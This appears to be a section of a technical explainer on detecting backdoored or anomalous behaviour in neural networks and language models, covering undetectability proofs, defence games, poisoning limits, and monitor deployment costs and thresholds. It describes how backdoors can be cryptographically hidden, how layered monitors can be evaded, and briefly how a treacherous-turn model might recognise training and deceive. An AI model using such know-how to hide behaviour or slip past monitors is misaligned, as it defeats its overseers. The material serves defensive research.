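Experiments test particular detectors on particular backdoors, so a new detector or a better-hidden backdoor can overturn their results. A proof can cover every detector with a given kind of access, as long as its assumptions hold. The results proved so far depend mainly on what the defender may read and whether the defender already has the suspicious input. Most concern backdoors and count an input as anomalous only if the backdoor changes the model's output on it, so they don't cover cases where the model gives its usual output for an abnormal reason, like the stored 68.

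Many of the proofs also limit the defender to efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every input is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the number of inputs.

### Searching without a suspicious input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company returns a model that is as accurate as promised but has a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can make a very slight change to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, and reverse the model's decision.

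A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms given the model's complete description, including every weight.

If one-way functions exist, an attacker can put a black-box undetectable backdoor into any model. Without the backdoor key, no efficient search using only queries can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

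That last guarantee holds even if the searcher has the weights, so producing a trigger for this kind of backdoor is infeasible at every access level. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor's mechanism, so someone reading the weights might well notice it. Weight access may therefore be enough to reject the model.

The result for weights is much narrower. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer, keeps the random weights into that layer fixed, and trains only the weights out of it. An attacker who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers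 relies on the same assumption. A similar result, which assumes that a different problem is hard, covers a network with one hidden layer of random units that set negative sums to zero, like those in the mail filter.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has zero gradients with respect to all its weights. This holds for every loss function. A detector that relies on weight gradients would receive only zeros, and fine-tuning by gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged. Gradients with respect to the input stay the same, because the function is the same. The conversion is easy to notice, though, since an ordinary network doesn't have zero weight gradients on every input.

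### Later results on inspection at rest

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks that the developer obfuscates after training, under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) programmed the random-feature backdoor using two standard Python libraries. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no detectable difference from clean models. These results make the attack look practical for anyone with basic programming skills. But a handful of tests can't establish that every efficient test would fail, so the claim of undetectability still depends on the lattice assumption.

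An undetectable backdoor may also give its owner little advantage over other people. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the random-feature model, people without the backdoor key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the owner's.

Their own backdoor gives its owner an advantage that nobody else can efficiently match, and it stays hidden even from a defender with all the weights and unlimited computation. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

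- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, no test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage greater than √(m/n), which is 0.01 for n = 1,000,000 and m = 100.

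This backdoor works differently from the loan example. The owner adds a secret vector to an input, which changes the input greatly but barely changes the model's output. Someone with unlimited computation could find such a pair of inputs by trying every input, but that wouldn't prove tampering, because honestly trained models of this kind have such pairs too.

### The backdoor defence game

A runtime defender has one thing that these defenders lack, the suspicious input itself. Christiano and colleagues study how much it helps by means of a game. They consider functions that take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. The attacker must choose functions from a fixed class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game goes as follows:

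1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. The two functions must disagree on x\*, but the chance that they disagree on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input from D, or f\* with x\*.
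5. The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second.

The defender sees the full description of the function, the input and the output. It can also request random inputs from D and the function's outputs for them. These examples resemble a trusted set, but up to a proportion ε of them may show the backdoored output. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

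The defender could do little better than guess if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, x\*. Suppose there are about a million equally likely 20-bit inputs, and each function in F returns 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all the others. The attacker could choose the f that returns 1 for x\*, then an f\* that returns 1 for some other random input. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender gets a function that returns 1 for one random input, along with an input that is almost certainly a different one. The two cases look the same because f\* removes the 1 at x\* instead of adding one there.

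In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is then almost certain to be an input for which f returns 0, so f\* must return 1 for it. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, which causes a false alarm on about one input in a million. The random draw breaks the symmetry between the original function and the backdoored one. It also makes the attacker weaker than most real attackers, who can usually choose their trigger.

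### How flexible the class is

With unlimited computation, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)

or one half, if that is larger. The symbol Θ means that the chance of losing is proportional to VC(F) × ε, up to constant factors. As before, ε is the largest proportion of inputs on which the attacker may change the output. VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination.

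One class of filters calls a message spam if it has more than k links, with a different k for each filter. Such filters can give a single message either label. Given one message with two links and another with five, no choice of k makes the first spam and the second not spam. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

A low dimension makes a backdoor hard to hide. Suppose the original filter has k = 3 and the attacker wants it to let through a message with six links. The attacker has to raise k to at least 6, which also changes the label of every message with four or five links. If such messages are common, the change exceeds ε. In a more flexible class, the attacker could change the label of only one message.

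The proof also shows that, for a class of dimension d, the defender can always achieve a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker can limit any defender's confidence to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the best possible confidence is between 0.985 and 0.9996.

### Learning and voting

The defence that achieves this guarantee tries to predict what the original function would have returned for the suspicious input:

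1. Collect m − 1 random examples of the function's behaviour.
2. From these examples alone, predict the output for the suspicious input, using a learning method designed for the class F.
3. Repeat with new examples many times.
4. Reject the input if more than half the predictions differ from the actual output.

For d = 10, ε = 0.0001 and m = 2,500, if the function is clean, the learning method's prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m = 0.004. A false alarm requires more than half the votes to be wrong, which has probability at most 2 × 0.004 = 0.008.

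If the function has a backdoor, the learner may be misled by examples whose outputs the attacker changed. Each of the 2,499 examples has at most a 0.0001 chance of being one of these, so the chance that a vote uses any of them is at most 0.25. In the other votes, the learner sees only examples on which f and f\* agree, so it tends to predict the original output. That prediction differs from the output under test, so the defender rejects.

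Using more examples per vote would make the learner more accurate but would also expose it to more changed outputs. With m = 25,000, the error on a clean function would fall to 0.0004, but up to 92% of votes could include a changed output. Christiano and colleagues use m = 2,001 for this ε. The chance of meeting a changed output is then at most 0.2 per vote, which leaves a wider margin for chance variation between votes. The bounds become about 0.01 for a false alarm and 0.02 for a missed trigger, plus a term that shrinks as the number of votes grows. With 2,000 votes that term is below 0.0001, but the defence needs four million examples.

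The defence uses only examples and the output under test, not the function's description, so a defender who can query the model on ordinary inputs has enough access. The upper limit of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 applies even to a defender who reads every weight. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, reading the weights could therefore reduce the chance of losing from 0.015 to 0.00045 at best, a factor of about 33 that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. This conclusion assumes that the defender has unlimited computation, knows the class F and has a good estimate of ε.

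Christiano and colleagues describe a second defence with nearly the same guarantee. It picks a random function from F, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the one under test, and rejects the input if the two functions give different outputs for it. A backdoor that affects only a few inputs hardly changes which functions are close to the one under test, so the picked function probably lacks it. The picked function plays a similar role to the perturbed copies in functional attribution. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the random choice by sampling weights near those of the given network, which they expect to take less computation than repeated learning.

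### When reading the model saves time

The learning method in the first defence takes exponential time in general. An efficient learner can replace it when the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can usually find a nearly correct function from random examples. Every such class has an efficient runtime defence that uses only examples.

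The converse fails. In one counterexample, the attacker can add one exception to any function in a large family whose outputs look random. Nobody can efficiently learn such a function from examples, but a defender who can read its description only has to check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, the bit's value determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the output. The defence follows the suspicious input to its leaf and rejects the input if the path is too long. It needs no other example inputs and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

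Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 100 leaves and the defender wants a confidence of 0.99. The defender then rejects any input whose leaf receives at most 0.01/100 = 0.0001 of all inputs, that is, any input whose path has 14 or more questions. A clean tree has at most 100 such leaves, so the false alarm rate is at most 1%.

The original and backdoored trees give different outputs on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most ε of the total. If the paths to the two leaves contain a and b questions, at least 2^−(a + b) of all inputs follow both paths. With ε below 10⁻⁸, the paths must therefore contain more than 26 questions in total. The path in the original tree almost always has 13 or fewer, in which case the path in the backdoored tree has at least 14 and the defender rejects.

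Queries would also be enough for an efficient defence here, because a learner that chooses its own inputs can learn decision trees efficiently. This takes many queries, while the path check needs none. The check reads only the steps the tree takes on one input, so it resembles activation access more than a search through all the weights. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic.

It's not clear how far the idea extends. In Boolean formulas, which combine bits using gates such as AND and OR, a detector could check each gate and flag any input that produces a rare combination of values there. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple formula on only one input, the trigger, but the trigger doesn't look unusual at any single gate because random inputs produce each possible combination at every gate at least one eighth of the time. Rewriting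 the formula in an equivalent form does expose the trigger, so the defender may have to reorganise a computation before inspecting it.

### When full weights are not enough

For general programs, having the trigger and the program's complete description may not help a defender at all. Christiano and colleagues prove this for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any efficient computation on fixed-length inputs. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the output for only one input.

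The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions, but it is still far too slow for practical use.

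With unlimited computation, the same class is defendable. Its VC dimension grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while changing one input out of 2ⁿ makes ε exponentially small, so the product of the two approaches zero. The examples contain enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it. Therefore, ARC's expectation that runtime detection is much easier than a search at rest can't hold for every model, although it may hold for the models people train in practice.

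### Correcting an answer without detecting a backdoor

An operator may only need a safe answer, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) obtain a safe answer by querying the model on other inputs and combining the results.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but makes mistakes on some inputs. To compute 23 + 45 modulo 100, one can pick a random number, say 17, and use the program to compute 23 + 17 = 40, 45 − 17 = 28 and 40 + 28 = 68. These steps almost never trigger a backdoor that affects only 23 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always right.

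A similar method works when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. The mail filter's score, for example, is 1.75 × links − 2.5 × earlier messages. Suppose a backdoor changes the score of a message with two links and one earlier message from 1 to −4. A message with three links and two earlier ones scores 0.25, and one with four links and three earlier ones scores −0.5. The three messages lie on a straight line, so extending the trend back to the suspicious message gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the correct score.

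The full method chooses the two other points so that each looks like an ordinary random input, then repeats the process and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many numbers each input contains, but the method magnifies errors. With 100 numbers per input, the corrected answer is guaranteed to be within 1 only if the model is within 0.0005 of the linear rule on most inputs.

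Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. For another class of rules, which includes shallow decision trees, they can combine queries with labelled examples to produce an entire clean model. All these guarantees require the correct rule to belong to a suitable class. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the operator can test on random labelled examples.

Their setting reverses several choices that Christiano and colleagues make.

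| | Defence game | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input distribution and the correct function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input | A random draw | The attacker |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | Required by some methods |
| Aim | Decide whether the output has changed | Give an accurate answer that a backdoor can't influence much |

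In the mitigation setting, the attacker may choose the trigger, which is more realistic, but the operator must know that the correct rule is simple. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody can assume that a chatbot's correct answers follow a linear rule, so these methods are far from protecting chatbots.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gives a weaker query defence, which averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, provided the correct answers change smoothly. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or corrupt the answers throughout the area around an input. The 2024 methods avoid this weakness by querying inputs from the whole distribution.

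### Networks trained in the ordinary way

The white-box results for inspection at rest concern unusual networks. The random-feature models and the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues keep their first layer fixed, while training normally adjusts every layer. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues called their 2022 result a proof of concept, and they left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2026 construction that is closer to practice. It applies to pre-trained image classifiers, and no efficient algorithm can detect it if a standard problem in statistics is hard.

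Most of the backdoors in earlier experiments came from poisoned training data, and a recent proof limits what such attacks can hide. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. These attackers can install a trigger rule only if the model learns it from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can learn the rule too, by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

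Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key, one easily learned and one cryptographically hard. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together for the easily learned rule, but both stayed at chance for the hard one.

The result requires labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't help a defender who has never seen one. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights or controls the random numbers used in training. The defender's retraining doesn't use the suspect model's weights, so the main obstacle is finding enough triggered inputs, not getting deeper access.

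The proofs are harder to apply to a model that makes a treacherous turn, for which Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy. The inputs on which such a model misbehaves need not be random, so the defence game's guarantee doesn't cover them. Learning and voting may fail for much the same reason as fine-tuning, since the copies could learn the same deception. A mechanistic defence might work better if it could identify the computation the model uses to recognise training, but there are few examples of such defences.

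The negative result for circuits may not apply to such a model either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation the proof uses, though it may produce networks that are hard to understand for other reasons. The developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, one extra piece of information about how the attacker built the function would make the trigger easy to detect. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game that give the defender such information. They also ask whether efficient defence is possible for circuits with few layers, which remains an open question.

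Even the positive theorem offers little assurance for large networks, whose VC dimension can be enormous. If a class has a VC dimension of one billion, an attacker who may change one output in a billion can keep every defender from doing much better than guessing. This is the worst case over all functions in the class and all input distributions, so the theorem doesn't determine how well a defender could do on the functions that gradient descent finds.

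## Choosing an access level and running the detector

In practice, the choice of detector for a large language model depends on what access the operator has, how much compute each method needs and how many false alarms people can review, because the theorems don't determine which one to run.

### Who has which access

A developer has every level of access to its model, along with the training data and a record of the training process. Its servers already compute the activations for each customer request, so the main obstacles to running a detector are cost and delay.

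Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B has all the weights but usually not the training data. Customers who pay another company to run an open model receive only outputs, but if the company hasn't modified the model, they can download the same weights, run their saved conversations through them and read the activations.

Customers of a closed model can send queries and read the text that comes back. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities), which detectors such as ConfGuard need. Support is inconsistent. A user on OpenAI's developer forum writes in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had returned them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.4 returned the 20 most likely tokens with reasoning switched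 off, but that GPT-5.4-mini did not. On Google's forum, a user reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an error message.

Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. According to a September 2025 copy of its documentation, the interface ignores the log-probability setting. It also allows only one answer per request, so a detector that needs ten samples has to send ten requests.

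Most of this evidence comes from individual users and predates the companies' newest models. Before building a detector that needs probabilities, an operator should send a test request to check that the model returns them, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Detectors that need only text, such as BEAT, don't require this check.

### What each level costs

A detector that needs more access to the model isn't always slower. On a small image classifier, Keenan and colleagues measured 3 milliseconds per image for STRIP, which runs the model 100 times, and 64 milliseconds for TeCo, which runs it 75 times and needs only the predicted labels. Functional attribution, which uses perturbed copies of the weights, took 120 milliseconds with 2,000 copies but about 15 with 250, which made it faster than TeCo.

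Queries are more expensive with a language model. If BEAT sends ten requests that each contain a probe and the user's 1,000-token message, the customer pays for that message ten more times, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

Reading activations adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

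The Mahalanobis distance takes more computation than a linear probe because it uses a full covariance matrix. With 4,096 activations in each of 32 layers, scoring one vector per layer takes about 1.1 billion operations. That is only about 7% of what Llama 3.1 8B needs to process a single token, and the detector computes these scores once per prompt. The matrices hold 537 million numbers, or about 2 gigabytes at four bytes each.

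A detector that uses gradients needs a backward pass, which roughly triples the computation for each prompt. Functional attribution needs far more computation. At the speeds Keenan and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 2B, one H100 processor would need about 28 hours to process a million prompts with an activation detector and 139 days with functional attribution.

### Ten anomalies in a million inputs

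Suppose an operator monitors 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are anomalous, with a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs. It would catch 9 anomalies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,100 would be a real anomaly. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 330 hours.

This would be an excellent detector by the usual measure, AUROC, which would be about 0.995 if the detector's scores for normal and anomalous inputs were normally distributed with the same spread.

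Suppose the operator adds a second detector with the same error rates and reviews only inputs that both detectors flag. If the detectors' errors are independent, the second flags 90% of the 9 anomalies and 1% of the 10,000 false alarms that the first detector flagged. That leaves about 8 anomalies and 100 false alarms, which take less than four hours to review.

The gain depends on how the second detector treats the inputs that fooled the first.

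| What the operator reviews | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first detector flags | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Flags from both, with independent errors | 8 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Flags from both, if the second repeats 30% of the false alarms | 8 | 3,000 | 0.27% |
| Flags from both, if they make identical mistakes | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

In the third row, the second detector may still flag only 1% of normal inputs overall, but most of its false alarms are on inputs the first has already flagged. Two activation detectors are likely to behave this way, since both would score a prompt in an unfamiliar language as unusual. Their results on the quirky models were also closely correlated. A text monitor can read the same prompt and recognize it as an ordinary request for a recipe.

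For this reason, adding a second detector at another access level may help more than adding one at the same level. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared how a probe and two text classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe agreed less with one of the classifiers than the two classifiers agreed with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But the rankings covered only attacks, so they don't show whether the detectors raise different false alarms.

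Detectors with different access levels can still make the same errors. Functional attribution may also flag inputs in an unfamiliar language, and EleutherAI found that adding attribution patching gave no improvement over activations alone. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to complement activation detectors but leave measuring the overlap to future work.

An operator can measure shared false alarms without any known anomalies. On 10,000 held-out trusted inputs, two detectors that each flag 1% should have about one flagged input in common if their errors are independent. If they have 30 in common, requiring both to flag an input will remove only 70% of the first detector's false alarms.

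### Running the cheap detector first

Keenan and colleagues suggest using a cheap activation monitor with a low threshold to catch most candidates, then passing those to functional attribution for confirmation. The average cost per input is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of inputs that the first stage passes on. For Gemma 2 2B, the stages take about 0.1 and 12 seconds. If the first stage passes on 5% of inputs, the average is 0.1 + (0.05 × 12) = 0.7 seconds. A million prompts would then take about eight days on one processor instead of 139.

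A higher false alarm rate is acceptable in the first stage than in a detector used alone, because the first stage's flags only trigger another check. Lowering its threshold lets fewer anomalies through but sends more inputs to the stage that takes more compute.

Two stages can be more accurate than the second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, sometimes saw this when they screened prompts with a detector that uses little compute before using their strongest classifier. They suggest that the detector cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged by mistake, and few harmful ones. They also warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the first stage avoids the second.

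The same weakness affects Keenan and colleagues' arrangement. Functional attribution was most useful on the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a first stage that used this distance and passed on 5% of normal prompts would pass on about 7% of the triggered ones, and functional attribution would never examine the rest. At the same setting, TED, the best activation detector on that backdoor, would pass on about 26% of the triggered prompts.

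An operator can reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second stage. A 1% sample will probably miss an anomaly that occurs once. But if an attacker uses the same trigger 500 times, the chance that at least one use is in the sample is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

### Setting the threshold

Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%, but a 5% rate would mean 50,000 flags per million inputs. If reviewers can handle only 100 flags per million, the rate has to be 0.01%. Estimating such a low rate takes a lot of trusted data, because 0.01% of 10,000 inputs is a single input.

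Operators who have labelled examples of the harm can also weigh false alarms against misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. Ordinary prompts had a high weight because they are much more common than attacks. Someone looking for unknown mechanisms can't use this method, since estimating the miss rate requires known anomalies.

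A threshold's false-alarm rate also changes when the live inputs differ from those used to set the threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set two text-based safety systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target here, but they could as easily have been above it.

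### When inputs drift

Drift can also make a detector miss nearly every attack. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, many of which were close to a million tokens long. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 4 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is −0.999, barely above the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens.

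Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues balanced the two kinds of error better by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. That probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources.

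The trusted set itself can differ from normal traffic. When Keenan and colleagues added noise to their trusted images, the AUROC of functional attribution fell from 0.997 to 0.717 with averaging by class, but stayed at about 0.98 with plain averaging. Trusted images from a poor camera could therefore weaken one version of a detector without affecting another.

A sudden change in the share of flagged inputs can warn of an attack, but it could also come from a new group of users or a change to the model. Someone has to examine a sample of the flagged inputs to find the cause. If they are harmless, the operator can add similar inputs to the trusted set, then refit the detector and set the threshold again. Further training can also change the model's activations, so the detector needs refitting after each update.

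### Activation probes in commercial products

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published results on probes for their commercial models. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. They compared the error rates of their chosen probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Inputs | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
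|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

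The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the roughly 8% of cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the uncertainty is wide. On its own, the probe would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts, and it missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

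Anthropic's system monitors conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe runs on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation and passes suspicious exchanges to a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic in December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring requests without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no single jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

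Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' figures, most of the saving came before the probe was added. Screening traffic first with a smaller text classifier, together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, cut the computation to about 28% of what the previous generation needed. Using a probe for the first screening then cut it to 3.5%. The final system refuses slightly more requests than the two-stage version without a probe, 0.05% compared with 0.036%.

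These are mostly supervised detectors, trained on labelled examples of dangerous requests to recognize known harms rather than unknown mechanisms. They can flag a request for weapon instructions even if the model processes it in the usual way, but they could miss a backdoor that inserts a subtle error into harmless code, since it has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks. The results show that a company can read activations across its whole traffic with little extra compute, but not what error rates an unsupervised detector would have on the same traffic.

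### Matching the access level to the problem

A text monitor is a sensible start if a careful reader could recognise the failure from the transcript. An operator who worries that the model will give an ordinary answer for an abnormal reason should get at least activation access, or use a model that allows it. Anyone who gets a model from an untrusted supplier should ask for the weights and inspect them before deployment, because an attacker may have made the activations look normal.

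The choice of access level also depends on how early the detector must raise a flag. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared ways of detecting hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. On every model above 410 million parameters, the model's output confidence did about as well as activation probes or better. But the probes could raise a flag before the model produced its first token, which matters if a program will act on the answer immediately. The paper recommends combining the two when an early flag is needed.

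| Access level | Methods | What it cannot settle | Added cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text monitors, confidence scores, ConfGuard | Which of two mechanisms produced the same output | Almost nothing for confidence scores; a second model's run for a text monitor | The abnormal answer looks ordinary |
| Query | STRIP, TeCo, resampling, BEAT | Whether the model has a mechanism that never changes its output | About 10 to 100 extra runs per input | The edit removes the trigger, or the probe tests the wrong behaviour |
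| Activation | Mahalanobis distance, local outlier factor, probes | Whether an unusual activation affected the answer, if the detector can only read it | Far less than one extra run of the model | New topics cause false alarms, and disguised activations cause misses |
| Gradient | Attribution patching | Which cause matters when either alone would be enough | One backward pass, or about two extra forward runs | The estimate is close to zero for a component that matters |
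| Weight | Functional attribution, trigger reconstruction, pruning, comparison with an earlier version | Whether a model that passes every test is free of hidden behaviour | 12 to 26 seconds per prompt for functional attribution; minutes to many hours to scan a set of models | The backdoor has an unexpected form, or the trusted set lacks a harmless ability |
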